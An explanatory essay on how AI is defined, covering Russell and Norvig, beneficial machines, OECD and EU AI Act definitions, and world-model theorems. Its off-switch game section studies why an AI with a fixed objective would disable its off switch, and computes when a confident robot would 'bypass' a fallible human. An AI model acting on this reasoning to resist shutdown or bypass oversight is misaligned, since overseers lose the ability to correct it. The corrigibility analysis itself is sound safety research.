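Rosenbloom tentatively proposes that all three have adaptivity in common. He looks for a core that everyone could accept as necessary to intelligence, and leaves more controversial features as optional additions. So far he has identified this core from existing definitions and his own judgement, without formally consulting other researchers.

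The word "adaptivity" may make the agreement look greater than it is. An agent can adapt its actions to present circumstances, as a driver does by braking for a red light, or it can change through experience, as a learner driver does over several months. Immediate intelligence requires only the first kind of adaptation, which a thermostat also shows when the room gets cold, while Wang's definition requires the second. Someone who accepts that intelligence is adaptivity could therefore still agree with either Russell or Wang about the thermostat.

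Rosenbloom's three kinds of intelligence are more useful than the single word "intelligence" for describing a model that takes the ARC tests. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and plays well shows immediate intelligence and some learning. If it loses everything it learned when the session ends, it lacks the lifelong improvement that cumulative intelligence requires. Rosenbloom includes generality only in full-spectrum intelligence, so a machine that kept getting better at one game for years would have cumulative intelligence, although it would fall far short of Newell and Simon's standard of "any real situation".

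## Whether acting safely belongs in the definition

The opening of Russell and Norvig's third edition, in *Introduction*, mentions neither safety nor new situations. Russell and Norvig write there that the field "attempts not just to understand but also to build intelligent entities", but the sentence doesn't explain what an intelligent entity is. The fourth edition, as Alex quotes it, keeps both aims and explains that intelligent entities are machines that can compute how to act "effectively and safely" in many kinds of new situation.

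In the preface to the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig describe a related change. They previously defined the goal of AI as creating systems that try to maximize expected utility, with human designers supplying the objective. They no longer assume that the system knows the objective. It may be uncertain what people want, and has to act sensibly while it learns. This changes the account of where an agent's objective comes from, but the preface keeps the second edition's definition of AI as the study of agents, which does not mention safety.

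### The trouble with fixed objectives

Russell criticizes the standard model, in which people fix an objective and a machine pursues it. This works for chess, because the rules supply the objective, but few real tasks come with one. Russell and Norvig use the example of a self-driving car, which would never leave the garage if its only objective were safety, since every journey carries some risk. Even for chess, the model works only while the machine is confined to the board. According to Alex, the book warns that a machine that could act beyond the board, with winning as its only objective, might resort to blackmail.

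In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell traces the criticism to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960, after seeing Arthur Samuel's draughts program learn to beat its creator, Wiener warned that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

If a machine has the wrong objective, it does more harm the more capable it is, because it finds more ways to achieve the objective and is harder to stop. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell imagines a domestic robot that cooks the cat because the children are hungry and the fridge is empty. A robot with the same objective but too clumsy to catch the cat would do no harm.

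Russell's main real-world example in *Human Compatible* is the software that chooses what people see on social media, which companies typically design to maximize clicks. Russell argues that the software can get more clicks by changing users' preferences until their clicks are easier to predict, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. This is a plausible way for a simple objective to go wrong, but it isn't enough to support his claim that the consequences include the resurgence of fascism. He concedes that these algorithms are not particularly intelligent. If they did harm, it was mostly because they reached billions of people, so the damage from a bad objective depends on a machine's power as well as its intelligence.

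### Machines that pursue people's objectives

Russell defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve *its* objectives. His alternative is a beneficial machine, which he defines as beneficial to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve *our* objectives. Since those objectives are in people's heads, a beneficial machine will be uncertain what they are.

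In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell turns this into three principles. The machine's only purpose is to realize human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from the choices people make. A robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn that the owner wants coffee in the morning, but should not start wanting coffee for itself. Russell and his colleagues model this as an assistance game between a person and a robot. Only the person knows what is good for them, and the robot is scored by how much the person gains. Russell regards the standard model as a special case, suitable when people can specify the relevant objectives completely.

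People's choices are imperfect evidence of what they want. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game had preferred to lose. People's preferences also change, and Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person's wishes in 2022 or in 2035. If later wishes count, a machine could succeed by nudging people toward wishes that are easy to satisfy, and Russell accuses social media algorithms of doing this. The phrase "our objectives" is therefore much less exact than it looks, and disagreement between people adds a further problem.

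### The off-switch game

Turning a machine off is the obvious remedy if it starts doing harm. But a robot with the fixed objective of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even with no instinct for survival, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) showed how uncertainty about the objective can remove this reason.

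The robot can take an action at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the robot's uncertainty as a first move by Nature, which draws the action's value from a known distribution and reveals it only to the person.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

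- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching off: 0
- letting the person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A person who knows the value allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting gains 4 over the next best option. That 4 is the expected loss the off switch prevents, a 0.4 chance of losing 10. The robot keeps the switch working because the person's decision gives it information about its own objective.

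The gain from waiting depends on this information. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth less than acting. If the robot could not learn more, its uncertainty would not affect its behaviour, since it could treat the action as worth its average of 2.

The gain also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident or the person makes more mistakes. The table is for a person who makes the wrong choice equally often whether the action is good or bad.

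| Robot's probability that the action is good | Person's error rate | Acting at once | Letting the person decide | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 0% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 40% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 20% | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| 100% | 20% | 10 | 8 | −2 |

With these stakes, waiting helps only if the person errs less often than the robot would if it acted at once. A robot that is 60% sure would be wrong 40% of the time, so it should wait for anyone who errs less often than that. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect judge, and should bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake.

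Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action worth *U* is

P(allow) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

where a higher β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person in the example would choose wrongly about 27% of the time, and the gain from waiting would fall from 4 to about 1.3. Deferring is not always desirable, either. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

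The worrying case is a robot that is certain and wrong. Designers can't avoid it by making every robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a robot becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, especially if it has many actions to choose from. They acknowledge that their game is also limited because the robot can learn what the person wants only through the person's use of the switch. A robot with other sources of information might do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

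The result shows that a machine can have a reason to accept correction, but it doesn't guarantee that a real machine will. The robot is maximizing expected utility in every row of the table. When it defers, it does so because it is maximizing the human's utility and knows little about what that utility is. An equally intelligent robot with a fixed objective of its own would disable the switch.

### Can a dangerous machine be intelligent?

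The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, which Russell repeats in his interview with Quanta Magazine, a machine asked to make paperclips turns the whole planet into a junkyard of them.

If the thesis is right, safety is not part of intelligence, and a definition of AI that requires it is too narrow. Under that definition, the paperclip machine might plan better than any human and still not count as AI. "Dangerous AI" would be a contradiction in terms, and the definition would exclude the machines that people most need to discuss.

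The thesis is hard to deny under the rational-action definition, which measures how well an agent achieves its objectives, whatever they are. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in much the same way, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Someone who thinks intelligence includes wisdom about what to aim for can reject the thesis, but would mostly be disagreeing about what the word means.

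There is also the factual question of whether very capable machines would tend to end up with good goals. Some people expect them to because they think more intelligent people have more altruistic goals. Russell replies that there is little evidence for this and that, even if it were true, it would have no bearing on machines. That is slightly too strong, since a pattern in the only highly intelligent species we know would be some evidence. But it would be weak evidence, because people share evolved sympathies and a human upbringing, and a machine might have neither.

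In *Human Compatible*, Russell warns that if we put the wrong objective into a machine more intelligent than us, "it will achieve the objective, and we lose". This warning makes sense only if a machine can be intelligent without being safe, so Russell cannot consistently treat safety as a necessary condition of intelligence.

Read literally, the fourth edition's sentence also excludes fewer machines than the objection implies. It describes machines that *can compute how to* act effectively and safely, and a machine may be able to compute how to act safely without doing so. The paperclip machine could probably predict which of its actions people would call harmful, so it would qualify. But this reading makes "safely" a test of knowledge, while Russell's complaint about the standard model is about what machines do.

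### What "safely" could mean

One way to make safety part of intelligence is to measure harm by the agent's own standard. An agent in an unfamiliar place should avoid risks to whatever it values, as a robot exploring a new house should keep away from the stairs. An agent with any goal can be safe in this sense, so the orthogonality thesis is not an objection. But "safely" would then add nothing to "effectively", because an agent that maximizes expected utility already counts the harm it might suffer. This reading also conflicts with Russell's texts, because a robot that disables its off switch is acting safely by its own standard, and he wants to prevent that behaviour. Under his first principle, the machine has "no innate desire to protect itself". The agent's standard matches ours only if someone has already designed the machine to be beneficial.

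"Safely" may instead express a standard that competent work has to meet. Bridge building already includes making sure that bridges don't fall down, so this doesn't need a separate discipline. Russell's later statements fit this reading well. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it suggests that AI systems arrive from somewhere else, like an alien spaceship, and other people then have to make them harmless. He wanted the whole field to become more like aviation and nuclear power, with safety built in from the start.

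One weakness of the comparison with bridges is that a collapsed bridge no longer carries traffic, while a machine that harms people may do its job perfectly. For example, a program written to break into computers does its job when it breaks in. In the same talk, Russell imagined an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers but could not get them certified because they ate the passengers. The birds could fly, even though they were unacceptable as transport. Similarly, an unsafe AI system can be a bad product of the field without lacking intelligence, and Russell himself speaks of "unsafe AI systems".

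"Safely" also does badly on Carnap's requirement of exactness. Russell said in 2024 that "safe" is too general to define because it depends on context and culture. For regulation, he preferred to name a few obviously unsafe behaviors, such as a system copying itself without permission or advising terrorists on biological weapons. These examples are much clearer than the word, but they don't cover every harm a machine could do, such as cooking the family cat.

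The best-supported reading is that the sentence states the aim of a field. Its grammatical subject is "the field of artificial intelligence", and Russell usually describes the change he wants as a change in the field's aim. In 2015, Quanta Magazine reported his argument that the field's goal should be AI that is provably aligned with human values. In 2022 he called for "a change in the definition of AI itself", from a field concerned with optimizing a given objective to one concerned with machines that are provably beneficial to people. A field can fail at its aim without changing its subject matter. For example, a drug that kills patients is still a drug, even though medicine aims at health.

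The main evidence against this reading is the sentence's grammar. "Machines that can compute how to act effectively and safely" explains the phrase "intelligent entities", so the sentence seems to define the entities as well as the field. It also does not accurately describe what the field has been trying to do, since Russell writes that a single idea, "the more intelligent the better", has driven the history of AI. If the sentence describes the field's aim, it is therefore a proposal about what researchers should try to build, or a working definition in Wang's sense.

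*Human Compatible* avoids these difficulties by using separate words for intelligence and benefit. A machine can be intelligent, beneficial, both or neither, and the field can aim at machines that are both. This lets Russell describe the paperclip machine as highly intelligent but not at all beneficial, as his argument requires.

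## How the two ideas entered law and policy

Lawmakers need a definition of AI that covers dangerous machines, which they most want to control. The definition must also give an answer in every case, so that companies know whether a law applies to the software they sell. The most widespread definition describes a version of Russell and Norvig's agent that does not have to act rationally. Some policy documents still compare AI with the human mind, and an American statute lists such comparisons alongside rational action.

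### From the textbook to the OECD

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of official AI definitions in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They kept 37 of the 896 academic papers they screened, and read by hand more than 80 regulations, standards and policy documents, mainly from the EU, the United States, China and international bodies. Most of the official definitions went back to the OECD, whose expert group had adapted its account of AI from the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. The link to the textbook is secure because the group acknowledged it in 2019, but the OECD may not be the source of most definitions in countries outside the review.

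The OECD's group kept the structure of the textbook's agent and changed some of the names. An agent became an "AI system", and the agent function, which maps everything the agent has perceived to an action, became the system's "operational logic". Sun and colleagues call the definitions of an agent and an AI system almost identical. One difference is that a textbook agent acts, while much of the software that governments worry about only produces advice. A program that calculates credit scores, for instance, cannot refuse anyone a loan. The group therefore allowed the part of the system that acts to be a person, such as the bank employee who reads the score.

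Later revisions blurred another of the textbook's distinctions. In 2019 the OECD used "model" for a representation of the environment that a system consults. By 2024 an "AI model" could also be the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, which is close to the agent function. This ambiguity causes problems in the EU, where the AI Act gives different duties to companies that provide models and companies that provide systems. For neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that "model" should mean the architecture and trained parameters, and that "system" should mean the model plus other components, including an interface.

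The OECD's member countries approved a revised definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the EU adopted a very similar one in the AI Act the following year. The two organizations influenced each other, since the OECD wanted its revision to fit the law the EU was drafting. The table compares both definitions with the OECD's 2019 text, which Schuett (2019) quotes in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*.

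| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | "machine-based system" | the same | the same |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | the same as OECD 2023 |
| Inference | none | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | the same as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | adds "content" | the same as OECD 2023 |
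| Environment | outputs influence "real or virtual environments" | outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments" | the same as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | varies between systems | varies between systems | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | none | varies between systems | a system "may exhibit" it |

The change from "human-defined" to "explicit or implicit" objectives lets the definition cover systems such as language models, whose developers never wrote down all of the models' objectives. It also makes the element easy to satisfy, because one can attribute an implicit objective to almost any program, just as one can view a thermostat as an agent.

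### What lawmakers kept and what they dropped

The OECD and the EU kept the agent's inputs, objectives and influence on an environment in their definitions, but dropped any requirement that the system act well, even by the standard of its own objectives. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group still required the best action, but the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required a system only to generate outputs. None of the texts in the table requires a system to cope with new situations or to act safely.

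The legal texts have good reason to omit a standard of success. Schuett points out that a definition based on achieving goals would exclude a self-driving car that fails to achieve its goals because it cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, although this is exactly the kind of car that needs regulating. A court applying the rational-action definition would also have to decide how often a system must choose the best available action to count as rational. But without a standard of success, the legal texts define something closer to an agent than to intelligence, and a system can meet the legal definition of AI without being at all intelligent.

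The AI Act also distinguishes a system's objectives from its "intended purpose", the use its provider intends for it. For example, a company's virtual assistant may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work. The Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their intended purpose. The distinction resembles Russell's between a machine's objectives and ours, except that the provider sets the intended purpose, not the people the system affects.

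Some policy documents still define AI by comparing it with people. Krafft and colleagues found such comparisons in most of the definitions in policy documents from 2017 to 2019, and the British government's Office for AI referred in 2019 to tasks "commonly thought to require intelligence". UNESCO's definition, which Sun and colleagues quote, refers to a capacity "to learn and to perform cognitive tasks". This is close to the cognitive-function definition, though it doesn't mention human minds.

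### Five definitions in an American statute

The US Congress avoided choosing between the two ideas. Section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 offers five definitions of AI, as Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019) notes. They cover:

- a system that works in varied and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from experience
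- a system that solves tasks requiring "human-like" perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action
- a system "designed to think or act like a human", including neural networks
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
- a system "designed to act rationally", including software agents and robots that achieve goals

Schuett sees a strong influence of Russell and Norvig in the statute's definition. He cites their 2020 edition, which came out after the statute, but earlier editions have the same grid. The definition's third item covers both cells of the grid's human column, and the fifth covers acting rationally. The second and fourth items are versions of the cognitive-function definition, and the first is closer to definitions based on adaptation.

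A system needs to fit only one of the five items, so the definition includes everything that any item wrongly includes. A pocket calculator arguably qualifies under the fourth. The third oddly lists neural networks as systems designed to think or act like a human, though an engineer who trains one to predict electricity demand is not trying to make it humanlike. But the word "designed" is useful in the third, fourth and fifth items. A robot designed to act rationally still counts if it acts badly, so Congress could mention rationality without exempting machines that fail.

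Congress treated the list as provisional. The same section ordered the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by 13 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). That December, Aftergood reported in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS* (2019) that the Secretary had not produced one.

### Why "infers" decides most European cases

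The EU's definition has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission approved a draft of its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) four days later and formally adopted the text on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but companies and regulators have little other guidance.

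The Commission reads most of the elements so broadly that they exclude very little. A program has enough autonomy if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly, even when a person typed in all the data. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may", and the environment a system influences can be a flow of data. Ordinary payroll software could meet all these conditions. Separating AI from other software therefore depends on inference, which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition".

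Payroll software also derives outputs from inputs, so "infers" must mean more than that. The Commission stresses the words "infers how to" and applies them mainly to how a system is built. A spam filter qualifies because it learned from labelled emails how to recognise spam, instead of following a programmer's list of forbidden words. For a similar reason, Chollet does not count a program as intelligent if its author had already solved its puzzles. Both judgments depend on how much of the method came from the machine.

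However, the Commission also counts systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded, such as early programs for medical diagnosis. The preamble to the Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and doctors supplied the rules in those programs. The programs differ from payroll software only in degree, though one can defend the distinction on the grounds that a diagnostic program combines its rules to reach conclusions that no doctor wrote down, while payroll software carries out a fixed calculation. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, complained that the examples lack an obvious underlying logic and magnify a contradiction already in the preamble.

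The Commission places four kinds of system outside the definition:

- **Aids to mathematical optimisation**, such as machine-learning models that speed up established weather simulations
- **Basic data processing**, such as database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and charts of past sales
- **Classical heuristics**, such as a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions by preset rules
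- **Simple prediction**, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's

The exclusion of the chess program is surprising, since chess was one of the field's standard problems for decades. The Commission excludes it because it does not need to learn from data, but neither does a diagnostic program, and the Commission includes "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. Under the rational-action definition, a program that plays chess well is a clear success, though a narrow one.

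Two of the Commission's other reasons for excluding systems bring back ideas that the Act's wording had avoided. The Commission treats many years of use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, which gives the AI effect some legal weight. It also excludes simple forecasting systems "due to [their] performance", though it concedes that they may technically use machine learning. The guidelines therefore come close to setting a minimum standard of sophistication, although the Act itself has no standard of success.

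### A borderline case: linear regression

Linear regression, a method more than two centuries old, fits a straight line to data. Suppose a letting agency has records of three flats, of 40, 60 and 80 square metres, with monthly rents of €780, €1,040 and €1,180. Its software looks for the line that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, and finds

rent = 400 + 10 × area

The line misses the three rents by €20, €40 and €20. For a new flat of 70 square metres, the software predicts 400 + 10 × 70 = €1,100.

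This looks like an AI system under the Act's wording. It runs on a machine and has an explicit objective, to minimise the squared error. Its output is a prediction, which affects the world when a landlord uses it to set the rent. Most importantly, the software itself derived the numbers 400 and 10 from examples that paired inputs with correct outputs, then applied them to a new case, which is how the Commission describes supervised learning.

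The Commission nevertheless lists linear and logistic regression among its exclusions. It concedes that the excluded models can infer but says they do not go beyond "basic data processing". This conflicts with its own description of such processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage. The exclusion is also ambiguous. It covers systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", which could include the letting agency's software or only programs that make regressions run faster. The wider reading is more natural, because the Commission then explains why "those models" do not qualify, but a company that relies on it takes a risk.

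Whether logistic regression counts as AI matters more. It estimates a probability instead of an amount, and banks use it to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals among its high-risk uses. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a dispute between Commission departments over this technique had delayed the guidelines. That dispute may have caused the inconsistencies in the published text.

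The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left its definition of an AI system unchanged. The amendments changed the definition of a "safety component" and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, refer readers to the 2025 guidelines.

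### Should a law define AI at all?

Schuett argues that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to decide what a regulation covers. He says a legal definition should not include too much or too little, and should be precise, understandable, easy to apply and able to survive technical change. Some of these requirements have a basis in higher law. EU rules may not go further than their aims require, for example, and American courts can strike down a statute so vague that people have to guess what it means.

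The requirements overlap with those that Wang takes from Carnap, but "over-inclusive" means something different here. Most people would call a program that plays video games AI, so a dictionary definition should include it, but a legal definition that includes it is over-inclusive if the program poses no risk that the law is meant to reduce. Schuett finds existing definitions of AI flexible but far too broad and vague, and he doubts that any definition of the term could meet all six requirements.

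He proposes that lawmakers start from the risks they want to reduce, and define the techniques, uses and capabilities that cause them. One of his examples is a regulation for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". A police force could tell much more easily whether this applies to its software than whether the software is intelligent. But each added condition also creates a loophole. The rule would not cover a system that recognised faces equally well after a different kind of training.

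Schuett answers the objection that courts routinely interpret vague words by arguing that "AI" is vaguer than most, and that leaving the word to judges only changes who has to define it. A later version of his paper also considers the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which did define AI. He calls the term an "empty shell" there because two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses, largely determined what the proposal covered.

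This no longer describes the Act, whose final definition relies on the word "infers" instead of a list of techniques. The European Commission also states in its 2026 draft that a system must qualify as an AI system before it can be high-risk. A law that covers many uses needs such a threshold. Without one, rules written for automated credit scoring would also apply to a loan officer with a spreadsheet. Schuett could answer that a rejected applicant is harmed equally either way, and that a law on lending could protect the applicant without mentioning AI. The case for a threshold is stronger when the danger comes from the technology itself, such as when nobody can explain or predict what a system does.

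If the definition is too broad, the Act still imposes no duties on most of the extra systems, because it regulates only certain uses. But none of its rules apply to a system that a narrow definition leaves out, however that system is used. A bank that replaces a neural network with logistic regression may therefore no longer be subject to the high-risk rules. The new model will be easier to inspect, but it can still learn to discriminate if the records of past loans are biased.

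## Where the two definitions disagree

The US Congress avoided choosing between the two ideas by listing both, but anyone who has to choose needs to know which systems they classify differently. Russell's comparison of a search engine with a chess program is a useful test. The search engine, he writes, "remembers very well and cannot plan at all", while the chess program plans very well and cannot remember. This simplifies a little, since chess programs store positions they have already examined. Russell uses the comparison to argue that machine abilities are too uneven for a single scale of intelligence. But he defines intelligence by success, and by that definition the two programs sound alike, because each does what its makers want. To say how they differ, he had to name two cognitive functions, memory and planning.

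The table shows the results of applying both definitions to this pair and five other cases. The rational-action results also depend on how wide a range of situations each system can handle.

| System | Cognitive-function definition | Rational-action definition |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes, because it plans | Yes, but only at chess |
| Search engine that matches keywords | Yes, because it stores and retrieves information | Yes, if returning a list of pages counts as an action |
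| Protein-structure predictor | Yes if the function is "predicting", no if it is "working out a protein's shape" | Yes, for the single objective of accuracy |
| Language model answering questions | Yes, because it reads, reasons and explains | Yes, to the extent that its answers serve the user's objective |
| The same model working as an agent | Yes, for much the same reasons | Yes, and to a higher degree, because it can achieve objectives that take many steps |
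| Program that reproduces human errors | Yes, mistakes included | No if its objective is to get the right answer, yes if it is to match people |
| Swarm of simple robots that forages like an ant colony | Only if one describes the functions very broadly | Yes |

Both definitions count the search engine as AI, but most people would probably call a program that matches keywords just a search engine. People readily call the protein predictor AI, but neither definition explains why, since nobody works out a protein's shape in their head and the program does nothing except return one. They probably call it AI because it is a neural network trained on data. Ordinary usage often depends on the technique, which neither definition includes.

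### One model, two verdicts

The question-answering model and the agent can share the same trained network. Engineers turn the model into an agent by adding instructions, tools and a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. Under the rational-action definition, these additions can greatly change how intelligent the system is, even though the network stays the same.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for comparing machines with people and recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. This is because the parts are often secret or hard to separate, and a test of the model alone would not show how the system performs in use. The paper acknowledges that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Under the rational-action definition, that conclusion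 is correct if the "agent" is the person and the calculator together. Most people would say that the calculator makes the person more effective but no more intelligent.

### Programs built to make human mistakes

Most chess programs look for the best move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a program that instead looks for the move a person would play. Its developers trained nine versions on games from an online chess site, one for each band of playing strength, and each version was best at predicting players near its own band. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia matches human moves more than half the time. Chess offers over 30 moves per turn on average. Maia also shares some human biases, such as favoring captures and checks.

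Weakening an ordinary chess program does not have this effect. When Maia's developers limited how far ahead Stockfish could search, it became easier to beat but generally worse at predicting human moves, even those of fairly weak players. A weakened Stockfish and a version of Maia could therefore win equally often while making quite different mistakes. Neither definition distinguishes them, because both programs choose moves and both are equally good at winning. Preferring Maia as a model of the mind requires a definition from the human column of Russell and Norvig's grid, which measures fidelity to people.

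*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from chess to psychology. It describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. In one set of games where the task was to predict an opponent's moves, Centaur was right 64% of the time about human opponents but only 35% of the time about artificial ones. The people in the original study had shown the same weakness. The 35% is therefore a failure if Centaur's objective is to predict opponents, but a success if its objective is to behave like a person.

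A program that matches people's choices may not reach them the way people do, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* criticises Binz and colleagues for treating such a match as a sign that it does. Maia, for example, chooses chess moves without searching ahead, whereas a person who sacrifices a rook has usually considered what the opponent will do next. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) also notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind human decisions.

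### The argument that the definitions converge

The robot swarm is at the other extreme, since it acts effectively without resembling a person. Poole and Mackworth point out in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that an ant colony finds food, exploits it and adapts to changing circumstances better than any single ant could. Robots could do the same by leaving marks on the ground, as ants leave scent. The marks would store information that no robot itself remembered.

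One might still think that the two definitions agree about any system with broad enough abilities. The argument has two premises:

1. Acting well across many novel situations requires perceiving, predicting, learning and choosing.
2. People associate these functions with human minds.

If both are true, every broadly rational agent also meets the cognitive-function definition. The reverse does not follow, because a chess program plans but is useless away from the board, and even a system with every cognitive function might act badly. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. They also note that a self-driving car has to identify hazards quickly as well as correctly, and speed depends partly on hardware.

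### What a general agent has to know

The best support for the first premise is a theorem about prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that one can recover a model of an agent's environment from the agent's choices alone, provided that it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. By a world model they mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. They assume that:

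- the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change
- the agent has at least two actions to choose from, sees the complete state of the environment and does not act at random
- for any goal with up to *n* steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would

The last assumption is about competence only. The agent's preferences do not have to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, which current systems often break.

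The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot must push a sticky door ten times, and the door opens on 70% of pushes. The robot can choose either of two goals, that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times, and its first move commits it to one of them.

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* openings | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
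| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

A perfect agent changes its choice when *r* reaches 7. An observer who knows nothing about the door can infer from this that it opens on somewhere between about 64% and 74% of pushes. More pushes narrow the range, and similar bets reveal the probability of every other transition in the building. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

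|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001.

The result does not cover agents that choose actions only for their immediate outcomes. Such an agent must identify the action most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful limits on these probabilities can be inferred from the agent's choices, even if the choices are perfect. A thermostat that reacts only to the current temperature is one example. The theorem therefore suits the convergence argument, which concerns agents with broad abilities.

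Some of the assumptions are stronger than the result needs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that sometimes act at random, though the estimate is worse for agents that act at random. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

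The assumption of uniform competence is harder to defend when goals can be of any length. An agent that is 99% as good as the best possible agent at one step is only about 37% as good at repeating it 100 times. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is less than perfect and looks only at the present state, then for any fixed standard of competence, some goal is long enough that the agent will fall short of it. They conclude that real agents have accurate models only of the parts of the world that their goals depend on. An agent that shops online has to know what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but it can be completely wrong about the rest of the website. This weakens the first premise only slightly, since the agent still has to know the parts its goals depend on.

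A greater difficulty is that containing information differs from predicting. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their paper's title in the conference proceedings is *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the theorem better than "need". Something like Block's lookup table could pass every test in the proof if its makers had known the door well and written down the right choice for each bet. The table would contain the information, but its makers would have done the predicting and the learning, so the theorem does not show that a general agent has to learn. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly objects to including world models in the definition of reasoning, on the grounds that this confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs.

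The gap is smaller for real machines. Nobody can write down the right choice for every goal in a complicated environment, so a machine that chooses well has to work out many of its choices and needs some way to predict the results of its actions. But according to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), current language-model agents have pieces of a world model spread over their prompts, network weights, stored records, tools and control software, which makes the pieces hard to inspect or update.

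### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines that challenge the first premise. Conventional robots of the time passed information from a perception module to a central model of the world, then to a planner. *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes Brooks's robots, which were made of independent parts that each connected perception directly to action. They operated without supervision in ordinary offices. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look at a chair does not need to store its location.

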